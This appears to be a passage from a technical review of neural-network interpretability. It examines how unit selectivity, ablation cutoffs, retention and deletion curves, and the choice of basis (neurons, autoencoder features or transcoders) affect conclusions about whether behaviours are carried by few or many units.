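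Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much its removal raised the network's test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Batch normalisation, which standardises units' activity during training, made networks more robust to cumulative ablation and their units less selective. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and may even be harmful.

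Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't show what selective units do. They ablated single units in AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms.

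Both results can be true because each class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. A loss of 23 points in one class adds only 0.06 points to that average, and small gains in other classes can cancel it. Even if the network misclassified every youth hostel image, its overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 points.

Many other units behaved like the bed unit. Across three layers of AlexNet, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points.

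The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look large partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions. They rotated the layer's activity at random, which mixes all the units into an equal number of new directions, then set one direction to zero and reversed the rotation. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. The specialisation is therefore a property of the units and would not appear however the layer was divided.

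Zhou and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing five units reduced class accuracy by 28% and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units had a negligible effect. A class can depend on a small group of units even though no single unit has much effect on the classifier as a whole.

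When importance was measured by damage to the worst-hit class, more selective units mattered more, even though they tended to matter less to overall accuracy. Later work could therefore accept the correlations that Morcos and colleagues found without concluding that selective units are unimportant.

This specialisation depends on how the network is trained. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing that layer's units did much less class-specific damage, while removing units from the preceding layer did more damage.

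### Ranking neurons by information

Amjad and colleagues objected that single ablations reveal little in a network with many spare neurons, so they tested selectivity with cumulative curves. Their networks for digits and for pictures of clothing had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Their CIFAR-10 network had four hidden layers, of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. They trained networks with each of two activation functions in four ways: with no protection against overfitting, with a penalty on large weights, with dropout, and with both dropout and batch normalisation.

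To rank the neurons, they recorded whether each one was on or off for each image. If T is the neuron's state and Y is the class of the image, the three scores are:

- Entropy, H(T), which measures how much the state varies between images.
- Mutual information, I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y), which measures how much the state reveals about the class.
- Kullback–Leibler selectivity, the maximum over classes y of D(P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T)), which measures how far the neuron's behaviour on one class departs from its usual behaviour.

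The table gives the scores in bits for three imaginary neurons, with ten equally common classes.

| The neuron is on for | Entropy | Mutual information | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image of one class and no others | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Every image of five classes and no others | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random half of the images in every class | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Amjad and colleagues first ranked all the neurons in the digit network together and removed those with the lowest scores first. If mutual information indicates importance, this should do less damage than removing neurons at random. Instead, it did slightly more damage in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, and far more in networks trained with dropout. Informative neurons appeared less important than uninformative ones, in line with the earlier findings.

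### Why the curves reverse within a layer

The reversal occurs because mutual information tends to rise with depth. First-layer neurons detect general features that individually give little information about the class, and the second layer combines them into features of particular classes. In the dropout networks, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information than any second-layer neuron. Removing the least informative neurons first therefore took out almost the whole first layer before reaching the second, which left the second layer with almost no input.

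A small example with four imaginary neurons shows the effect.

| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information | Accuracy lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 8 points |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 2 points |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron is the more important one. But among all four neurons, the two least informative are the most important. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

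When Amjad and colleagues removed neurons from one layer at a time, the order of the curves generally reversed. In ReLU networks, removing neurons with high mutual information or selectivity usually did more damage than random removal, and removing those with low scores did less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of the clothing network, where removing the least selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones. The scores had little connection with importance in networks with the smoother sigmoid activation function or batch normalisation.

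Simpson's paradox can explain only part of the disagreement with Morcos and colleagues, though Amjad and colleagues believe it reconciles the two sets of results. Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlations separately for each layer. In their CIFAR-10 network, selectivity correlated negatively with importance in the early layers and did not correlate with it in the later ones. Differences between the networks may explain the rest, since the one Morcos and colleagues used was convolutional and had batch normalisation.

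The paradox can affect any ranking whose scores vary systematically with depth. A curve for the whole network may mostly show the effect of removing entire layers. Drawing a separate curve for each layer is a simple way to check for this.

### Reading redundancy from both ends

Removing neurons from the top of the ranking in one run and from the bottom in another can reveal whether a layer has duplicate neurons. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing the other 180 changed almost nothing. The 180 were therefore idle, but this result doesn't show that all 70 active neurons were necessary.

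In the fourth hidden layer, by contrast, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons, starting with the highest-ranked, to eliminate classification. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy when all the layer's other neurons were removed. They concluded that the layer was highly redundant, because the network could still classify after losing more neurons than it needed.

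Scores for individual neurons cannot detect this redundancy. If two neurons always have the same state, each one's score counts all the information they share, although the network may need only one of them. Individual scores can also be too low for neurons that are informative only in combination. Suppose there are two classes, and an image belongs to the first exactly when one of two neurons is on and the other is off. Each neuron alone may have zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it. Amjad and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, where neurons varied a lot but individually carried little class information, and the ranking did hardly better than chance.

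### Using selectivity and needing it

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) and a companion paper from the same year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, both interpret these cumulative curves as evidence that selectivity is beneficial, though the companion paper says "mildly" beneficial. But *Selectivity considered harmful* also points out that ablating a unit only tests a network that has already learned to work with that unit, so it cannot establish whether the network had to learn selective units.

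They therefore changed the training by adding the term −α × (average selectivity) to the usual classification loss, so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Discouraging selectivity raised the test accuracy of ResNet18 by over two percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around two points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every model they tried. They also checked that the selectivity had not just shifted from single units into combinations of units.

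These results are compatible with the ablation curves. A trained classifier may depend heavily on its selective units even though another classifier could do the same task without them. Cumulative ablation measures only how much the trained classifier depends on those units.

### Better rankings for a single class

*Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation* (Zhao and Zhang, 2021) ranks channels by how consistently they respond to the layout of a class's features. The method treats a channel's map for one image as a table of connection strengths between points, adds the connections from strongest to weakest, and records the step at which a loop with an empty middle first appears. Feature entropy measures how much that step varies across 100 images of the class, so a low value indicates that the channel's response pattern is stable across them.

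Zhao and Zhang tested the ranking on images of partridges, using the last convolutional layer of the network VGG16, which has 512 channels. When they removed the channels with the lowest feature entropy first, accuracy on partridges fell to zero after about 38 removals, or 7% of the layer. Accuracy fell more slowly when they ranked channels by class selectivity or by any of four other measures. The test favoured feature entropy somewhat, because they randomly rescaled the images' values, which disturbs scores that depend on the size of a channel's activity.

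Removing the channels in the opposite order raised accuracy on partridges from 54% to 100% by the time 96% of the layer was gone, after which accuracy collapsed. This rise alone is not evidence of better recognition, because a network that calls every picture a partridge would also score 100%. Zhao and Zhang therefore repeated the test for all 1,000 classes using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images inside and outside the class. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.759 to 0.945. Always giving the same answer would score 0.5, so the gain was real, although a network reduced in this way is useful only for detecting one class. Ranking by class selectivity gave 0.917, which supports the view that selectivity is informative about single classes.

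In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined linear probes, a different way of finding important units. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the class from the activity of a group of units. Researchers often assume that the network uses any information a probe can extract. Hayne and colleagues tested this assumption in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups according to their selectivity for a class and their average activity. They trained a probe on each group, then set the group's activity to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of likely answers.

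Probes worked best on units that strongly favoured the class and on units that strongly favoured other classes, but removing the latter had no effect on recognition of the class. In all four networks, removing a group of units that were both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. Removing one such group from AlexNet pushed "bookcase" down by almost 300 places, though removing a group never moved "junco", a kind of bird, by more than 60. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing other groups also did considerable damage.

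Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found selectivity a weak predictor because they averaged over active and inactive selective units. This is plausible, but zero ablation may exaggerate the role of activity. Setting a unit to zero changes a highly active unit more than a less active one, even if both carry the same information. Repeating the experiment with each unit set to its mean activation instead of zero would help separate these explanations.

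## When do curves and thresholded attribution disagree?

The choice of cutoff can change the size of a finding without changing its direction, as in the modularity study by Han and colleagues. The study covers 46 tasks in six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks test language, 20 formal reasoning, nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. For each task, the top 0.1% contained between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

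Han and colleagues used counterfactual replacement to ablate the neurons selected for one task while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. Language neurons were the most specialised. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The weakest result was for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

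### The direction holds, but the size does not

Han and colleagues varied the ablation cutoff in only one model, Qwen2.5-32B, where the same-domain loss was significantly larger than the other-domain loss at all four cutoffs. In the table, the first column of numbers is the same-domain loss divided by the other-domain loss, and the second is the difference between them. The last column is the same ratio calculated from only the additional accuracy lost since the row above.

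| Neurons ablated | Ratio of losses | Difference in losses (points) | Ratio of extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.9 | 13.8 | – |
| Top 0.1% | 9.0 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Top 1% | 4.7 | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| Top 5% | 2.6 | 26.4 | 1.3 |

The direction is therefore robust, but the size is not. Modularity is greatest at the strictest cutoff when measured by the ratio, but at the loosest when measured by the difference. We can't conclude much from either trend alone, because both summaries have a fixed end point. If the experimenter ablated every neuron, the task used to rank them would no longer matter, so the ratio would be 1 and the difference 0.

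The four cutoffs are more informative when treated as four points on two deletion curves, one for each kind of task pair. The last column then compares how steeply the curves fall. Going from the top 1% to the top 5% adds only 1.3 times as much damage inside the domain as outside it, so most of the specialisation is near the top of the ranking. The ratio may fall partly because tasks in the same domain have less accuracy left to lose by that point.

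The replacement value also affects the size of the ratio. For language neurons in the same model, the ratio was 49 with counterfactual activity, 10 with the mean and 12 with zeros. Same-domain losses were larger with all three values.

A fixed percentage also causes a problem when models differ in size. As a control, Han and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 Small, which fails most of the reasoning tasks. Its neuron overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. They conclude that modularity appears only when a model can do the tasks. But GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, compared with more than a thousand in each large model. Overlaps between such small sets are noisier, so comparing the models at several set sizes would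 be more convincing.

### Two retention curves that cross

In the modularity study, changing the cutoff altered the size of an effect. Changing the summary can also reverse a comparison between two models, as in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a single-author preprint by Elimadi (2026). Researchers often take it as a good sign when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity well or when a few features receive most of the attribution. Elimadi asked whether models with these properties also have smaller circuits.

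To get two models that differ in this respect, he trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens, one normally and one adversarially. In adversarial training, a search finds small changes to the input vectors that make the model's predictions worse, and the model learns to predict well despite them. Both copies still completed at least 99% of indirect-object sentences correctly. The adversarially trained model used 1,196 autoencoder features on these sentences and the standard one used 1,612, so the adversarially trained model was simpler by this measure.

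Elimadi then ranked the 32,491 connections in each model by integrated gradients and measured faithfulness at 16 circuit sizes, using counterfactual replacement. The table shows eight of those sizes.

| Connections kept | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
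| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The area under the curve was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, which suggests that the standard model has the more compact circuit. But the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 connections to reach 90% faithfulness, while the standard model needed 4,000. To reach 95%, the adversarially trained model needed 2,000 and the standard model needed 16,000.

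Both results are correct. The standard model's curve is higher from 64 to 512 connections, then flattens at around 0.9. The other curve overtakes it between 512 and 1,000 connections. The area includes the early part of the curves, whereas the size at a high target depends only on the later part.

If one retention curve lies above another at every size, the choice of summary can't reverse their order. The higher curve has the larger area on any axis and reaches every target at the same size or a smaller one. If the curves cross, their order depends on how much weight the summary gives to each side of the crossing. For example, a gap at 100 connections counts a hundred times as much as an equal gap at 10,000 on a logarithmic axis, but the same on a linear axis.

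### The order of the areas depends on the axis

Elimadi computes the area on a logarithmic axis running from one connection to all 32,491. He does not divide by the length of the axis, so circuits that were perfect at every size would score about 10.4, not 1. Circuits with fewer than 512 connections occupy 60% of this axis, compared with less than 2% of a linear one.

The order of the two models reverses when the areas are recalculated on a linear axis from Elimadi's published values. Divided by the length of the axis, the areas are 0.944 for the standard model and 0.964 for the adversarially trained one. The order also reverses on a logarithmic axis that starts at 256 connections instead of one, although the gap is then very small (4.11 against 4.14 on Elimadi's scale).

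The standard model's lead in area therefore comes entirely from circuits with fewer than 256 connections. Neither model's circuits work at those sizes, where faithfulness is mostly negative. Keeping only the top connection gives a faithfulness of about −1 in both models, far worse than full ablation. Elimadi suggests this happens because he ranked connections by the absolute size of their scores, which puts some connections that oppose the right answer near the top. Ranking by signed score could change this part of both curves, and perhaps which model has the larger area.

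For these reasons, the area is weak evidence that the standard model has the more compact circuit. Elimadi uses it only to describe how well partial circuits work, and bases his claim about circuit size on the targets of 85% and above.

### The size of the advantage depends on the target

Different faithfulness targets give very different ratios. The rows for 89% and 99% below follow from the published values, which have two decimal places.

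| Faithfulness target | Standard | Adversarially trained | Standard ÷ adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 89% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8 |
| 99% | 32,491 | 16,000 | 2 |

The result at 90% is especially sensitive because the standard model's curve is almost flat there. Its faithfulness rises only from 0.89 to 0.91 between 2,000 and 8,000 connections, so a change of 0.01 could halve or double the result. The coarse grid of measured sizes adds more uncertainty. If the curves rise steadily between those sizes, the standard model reaches 90% between 2,000 and 4,000 connections and the other model between 512 and 1,000, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to almost 8.

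The result at 95% depends on what counts as reaching the target. The adversarially trained model first passes 95% at 2,000 connections, but falls back to 92% at 4,000 and stays above the target only from 8,000. If the circuit has to stay above 95% as it grows, the advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

The direction of the difference is better supported. Elimadi trained six adversarial models of different strengths, and all six needed fewer connections than the standard model to reach 90% and 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on different text, the adversarially trained model also needed fewer at both levels. The standard model's lead at 70% reversed in the second pair, where the adversarially trained model needed 512 connections and the standard one needed 1,000.

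These results still call for caution because each curve comes from one run on the same 200 prompts, and Elimadi did not measure how much the results vary between standard training runs. The curves may also differ because of the ranking. Adversarial training makes a model's output less sensitive to small changes in its input, which could make gradients better estimates of the effect of a large change. Integrated gradients would then find the important connections more easily in the adversarially trained model, even if both models had equally small circuits. The adversarially trained model also scored higher on area with a second gradient method (−0.70 against −0.97), but both areas were negative and Elimadi could not rule out a bug in his implementation. Exact ablation or a learned ranking would be a better test.

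### Adding up scores is different from testing sets

Elimadi also reports how many features it takes to account for a given share of the total attribution. To compute this cumulative attribution share, sort the units by the absolute size of their scores and add the scores up from the top. If aᵢ is the score of the unit at rank i, the share for the top k of n units is

share(k) = (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|) / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

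The top k units' share of the total attribution score measures how unevenly the method distributed credit, rather than what a set of units can do. Plotted against k, it looks like a retention curve, rising from 0 to 1 and rising early if a few units have high scores. But it only adds up individual scores and requires no ablation of sets.

Integrated gradients can give each unit in a two-unit circuit a score of 0.5 whether both units are needed, either one is enough, or each independently supplies half of the output.

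| Circuit | Attribution share of one unit | Output if only one unit is kept | Output lost if one unit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Either is enough | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent halves | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The attribution share is the same in every row, while the causal curves are completely different.

Units that oppose the answer also make the two methods disagree. Suppose five independent units have effects of 0.8, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The absolute effects sum to 1.6, so the first unit has half of the attribution but recovers 80% of the output. The first two have 75% of the attribution and recover 120% of the output. Attribution share never falls as units are added and never exceeds 1, so it can't show that a circuit overshoots the full model or that adding a unit makes the circuit worse.

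The number of active features also affects the comparison. In Elimadi's models, 90% of the attribution came from 276 features in the adversarially trained model and 343 in the standard one. These are 23.1% and 21.3% of the active features, so the standard model is slightly more concentrated by percentage, though less concentrated by count. Elimadi prefers counts because they show how many features a researcher would have to inspect. That is reasonable for estimating workload, but percentages are closer to the usual meaning of concentration.

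The pool also depends on a cutoff. It includes every feature that is active at a relevant word in at least one prompt, and the autoencoder counts a feature as active only above the cutoff, which was 0.785 for the standard model and 0.741 for the adversarially trained one. A lower cutoff should normally admit more features, so this difference probably does not explain why the adversarially trained model had fewer.

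Elimadi compares attribution shares of features with causal curves of connections. Because both the units and the type of measurement differ, it is hard to tell why the feature counts and the circuit sizes disagree. A retention curve for the same autoencoder features would show whether fewer active features also means a smaller causal set.

### Cutoffs in simulated aphasia

Some researchers test several cutoffs before choosing one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried to reproduce in language models two language disorders that can follow brain damage (*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, 2026). People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained models on transcripts of patients with each disorder and ranked the units by how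 much they contributed during that training. The models were OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 separate blocks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token.

They compared selections from the top 0.5% to the top 10% of units. For each selection, they recorded a profile of how important its units were for various grammatical constructions, measured by ablating units one at a time. The profiles for cutoffs between 1% and 5% had rank correlations above 0.85 with the profile at 2%, so they chose 2%.

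This is better than choosing a cutoff without any test, but the selections are nested. The 1% set makes up half of the 2% set, which makes up 40% of the 5% set. Their profiles would be somewhat similar even if the added units had quite different roles. A stricter test would compare the units ranked between 2% and 5% with the top 2%.

Wang and colleagues then damaged the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of units by overwriting their weights with random numbers, and gave the models a text version of a clinical aphasia test. Scores fell steadily, and further than after random damage of the same size. In OLMo, the curves for the two disorders converged as the damage increased. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke units lowered the score faster, and the gap widened around 2%. The amount of damage therefore affects how distinct the two disorders appear. Since 2% was the largest amount tested, these curves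 do not show whether the gap would last with more damage.

The test has its own cutoff of 93.8 out of 100, above which clinicians treat scores as normal. Before any targeted damage, the models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. The whole curve is more informative here than the diagnosis, because losing about one point is enough to count as aphasia.

### Cutoffs that remain in threshold-free methods

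Averaging over cutoffs is another way to avoid choosing one. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) did this for heatmaps that explain how an image classifier diagnoses skin lesions. The score is the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the lesion, so it tests which pixels the heatmaps highlight rather than the effect of ablation. A method called LIME ranked fourth of seven with a cutoff of 0.3 on the heatmap's values and first with a cutoff of 0.7. Averaged over 19 cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.95, it ranked second, behind XRAI.

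The ranking no longer depends on one cutoff, but it still depends on the scale of the heatmap. Squaring every value between 0 and 1 would keep the pixels in the same order but lower most of the values, so fewer pixels would pass each cutoff and the area would change. A cumulative ablation curve uses only the order, so this rescaling doesn't affect it.

The length of the axis also affects the area. LIME's overlap with the lesions was 0.1565 at each of the three cutoffs that Aksoy reports separately, but its area was 0.1409 because the axis is only 0.9 long (0.9 × 0.1565 ≈ 0.1409). Aksoy describes this as a 10% difference between the two kinds of evaluation, but dividing the area by the length of the axis would remove it.

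Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, studies whole layers rather than single units. He measures how well each layer's activity separates two kinds of text, such as credible and not credible, and divides the resulting curve into regions around its peaks. The method scores every region and discards none for a low score, but it ignores peaks below 0.5% of the curve's maximum and merges regions if the dip between them is shallower than 3% of that maximum. Henry says the 0.5% floor was an initial empirical choice. Later ablations suggested that it lets in few inactive regions, but they could not show whether it excludes active ones.

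An experimenter also needs to set a minimum effect size for counting a region as causally active. Henry found two regions in the model Pythia-1.4B that separate texts by the order of events. Suppression reduced the separation by 46.5% in the first region and 77.5% in the second. Both count as active if the minimum is 25%, but only the second does if it is 50%.

Such a rule strongly affects enrichment ratios, which compare how often selected parts are active with how often other parts are. Suppose 90 of 100 selected parts and 60 of 100 others have an effect of at least 5%, while 30 selected parts and 2 others have an effect of at least 50%. The enrichment is 1.5 at the 5% cutoff and 15 at the 50% cutoff, although the network and the selection are the same. Large ratios at strict cutoffs are also less certain, because they depend on a few cases in the comparison group. If a third part in that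 group had an effect of at least 50%, the ratio would fall from 15 to 10.

### When to use a cutoff and when to use an area

Some questions require a definite set of units. An engineer editing or monitoring a model has to decide which units to change or watch, and a researcher asking whether two tasks share neurons needs two sets to compare. In these cases, the purpose can determine the choice of k. For example, Han and colleagues ablated the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% when they wanted the damage to show in a single written answer. In an explanation of how heat affects rubber, ablating language neurons then caused grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons did the opposite.

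A cutoff on the output can also reflect a real requirement. If someone needs a circuit that reproduces 95% of a behaviour, the right measure is its size at 95%, and its performance at 50% is irrelevant. Researchers should fix the target before drawing the curves, because someone who had already seen Elimadi's curves could choose a target that gives either model the smaller circuit.

An area is better for comparing many rankings or models when no particular size matters, as on a benchmark. It uses every measured point, so an error at one size has less influence, and nobody can choose a convenient cutoff afterwards. But it still depends on the axis, the replacement value, the output measure and the ranking, and two very different curves can have the same area.

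If the curves don't cross, an area is a fair summary of which one is higher. If they do, researchers should report where they cross and give the sizes at several targets, as Elimadi does. Overlap between tasks can likewise be plotted against the size of the sets, and Han and colleagues' four cutoffs give the first four points. Testing more sizes between 0.1% and 5%, with ablations in all six models, would show whether specialisation fades at the same rate in each.

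## Do language models carry a behaviour in few units or many?

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed a large share of the attention heads from trained transformers with little loss of performance, and could reduce some layers to a single head. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality. The specialised heads were the last to be pruned.

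*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) interprets these results as a sign of redundancy, and cites newer work in which a head's effect depended on context. In the toy model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), with H heads and F hidden features in the data, greedy pruning could remove about H − F heads before performance suffered, which left roughly one head per feature.

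Pruning a whole model doesn't show how many units carry one particular behaviour, and heads are coarse units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 234 heads and MLP blocks but 239,616 MLP neurons, so ten units are 4% of the network in the first case and 0.004% in the second. When the units are sparse-autoencoder features, the number of candidates also changes with the prompt, because a feature gets a nonzero attribution score only if its activity differs between the original prompt and the counterfactual. Between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had a nonzero score.

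### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues compared bases directly on one behaviour, subject-verb agreement, in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts cover four sentence types, two of them with relative clauses. Some are as simple as "The parents", while others put a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, the researchers ranked the units on 300 pairs of original and counterfactual prompts and tested the ranking on 40 other pairs.

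They ranked the units by integrated gradients and measured faithfulness and completeness under mean ablation at many circuit sizes, which gave a retention curve and a deletion curve for each basis. The units were the individual coordinates of the residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs, and MLP activations (the neurons), as well as sparse-autoencoder features for the first three.

The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates that performed equally well. Each layer of this model has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates, so the neuron circuits were about 350 times smaller as a share of their basis.

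Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Ranking the units with RelP, the modified gradient method described earlier, closed this gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so part of the apparent spread over neurons had come from the earlier ranking method. RelP also improved the faithfulness of circuits made of MLP outputs or residual-stream coordinates, but it hardly helped the autoencoder features.

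The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each word position, so the circuit contains at most 200 different neurons, or 0.04% of the model's 458,752. The figure excludes the attention heads, which have to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position just before the verb. Each test ablated only one kind of unit, so the heads worked normally while neurons were ablated. The 200 neurons are therefore enough for subject-verb agreement without the other neurons, but they still need the attention heads.

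Agreement looks concentrated when researchers count neurons, but less so when they count connections. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between the top 1,000 neurons. Their best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, so a researcher who counts connections might not call agreement concentrated.

Neurons kept their advantage over output coordinates when the researchers computed the scores without counterfactual prompts, and when they replaced activity with zeros instead of means. In Gemma-2-2B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller, and Gemma-2-9B gave a similar result. Autoencoders with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 didn't produce much smaller circuits in Gemma-2-2B, so a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily concentrate a behaviour in fewer features. But all these tests use short template sentences, and a small circuit for agreement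 may not handle agreement in ordinary prose.

### Why one basis is sparser than another

Neurons and MLP outputs belong to the same computation. An MLP block computes

output = W_out φ(W_in x),

where x is the input vector, W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, and φ is a nonlinear function. The neurons' activities are the values after φ. The important property of φ is that it works elementwise, meaning that it transforms each coordinate without looking at the others. Llama's version also multiplies two projections of the input together, but again one coordinate at a time.

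Because φ acts on each neuron separately, rotating the coordinates before φ changes what the network computes. For example, applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Since φ can switch one coordinate off while leaving another on, training can give different neurons different roles.

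The coordinates of the output have no such role. The block adds its output to the residual stream, which later layers read through their own matrices. If we first move the normalisation's scaling factors into those matrices, we can rotate everything that enters the stream and apply the reverse rotation to every matrix that reads it without changing the network's predictions. The computation therefore doesn't favour the old coordinates over the new ones. Researchers call a basis privileged if the architecture encourages features to line up with its coordinates, which is true of the neurons but mostly not of the output coordinates.

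A small example shows how this affects a curve. Suppose one neuron has an activity of 2 and four output weights of 0.5. It writes 1 to each of four coordinates, and a later layer adds them up to get 4.

| Units removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron basis | 4 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Output basis | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The behaviour is perfectly concentrated in the first row and perfectly distributed in the second, although both describe one network processing one input.

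Arora and colleagues offer the privileged basis as a hypothesis, and their attribution scores fit it. Neurons' scores varied more than those of the other units and included more extreme values, so the top few neurons account for more of the effect. But the high-scoring neurons were spread across many layers, while most of the high-scoring MLP output coordinates were in the last two. A curve for whole layers could therefore make the effect look more concentrated in the MLP outputs, even though a curve for units would show it more concentrated in the neurons.

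### Are neurons too entangled to study?

Many researchers moved from neurons to learned features because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The agreement results weaken one part of that argument, the belief that no small set of neurons could account for a behaviour. They don't show whether each neuron in the set has one meaning. In one agreement circuit, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that fires on plural nouns in several languages. Another has high positive activity on the English word "it" and strongly negative activity on various Russian nouns and pronouns, which is harder to describe in a phrase.

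A transcoder is a learned replacement for an MLP block that computes roughly the same output using a few active features at a time. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for features whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers, such features typically produced about half or more of all feature activity. Across transcoders for four sizes of Gemma 3, the late-layer share ranged from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Researchers who study transcoder features instead of neurons are therefore often still studying neurons.

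The overlap was much smaller in early layers. This matters for grammar because the only task-selective neurons Han and colleagues found in the early layers of their six models were for language tasks. Neurons were also worse than transcoder features at detecting specific two-word phrases. When Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best neuron and the best transcoder feature for each of 1,500 phrases, the feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did.

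A neuron's meaning also depends on how active it is. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activity, but clearly harder across their whole range of activity, because their weaker responses had other causes. A retention curve doesn't separate strong responses from weak ones, since keeping a neuron keeps all of its responses. The claim that neurons are too entangled therefore still holds for early layers, weak activity and very specific concepts, but it is a poor reason to avoid neurons when tracing a behaviour such as agreement.

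### Different behaviours in one model

The answer can depend on the behaviour, even when the model and the basis stay the same. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, studied three kinds of question in Gemma-2-2B. Each question combines a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city". They linked autoencoder features in neighbouring layers if their activity rose and fell together across the words of a prompt, and treated each connected group as a unit. For most questions, zeroing two or three of these groups changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing any of the others.

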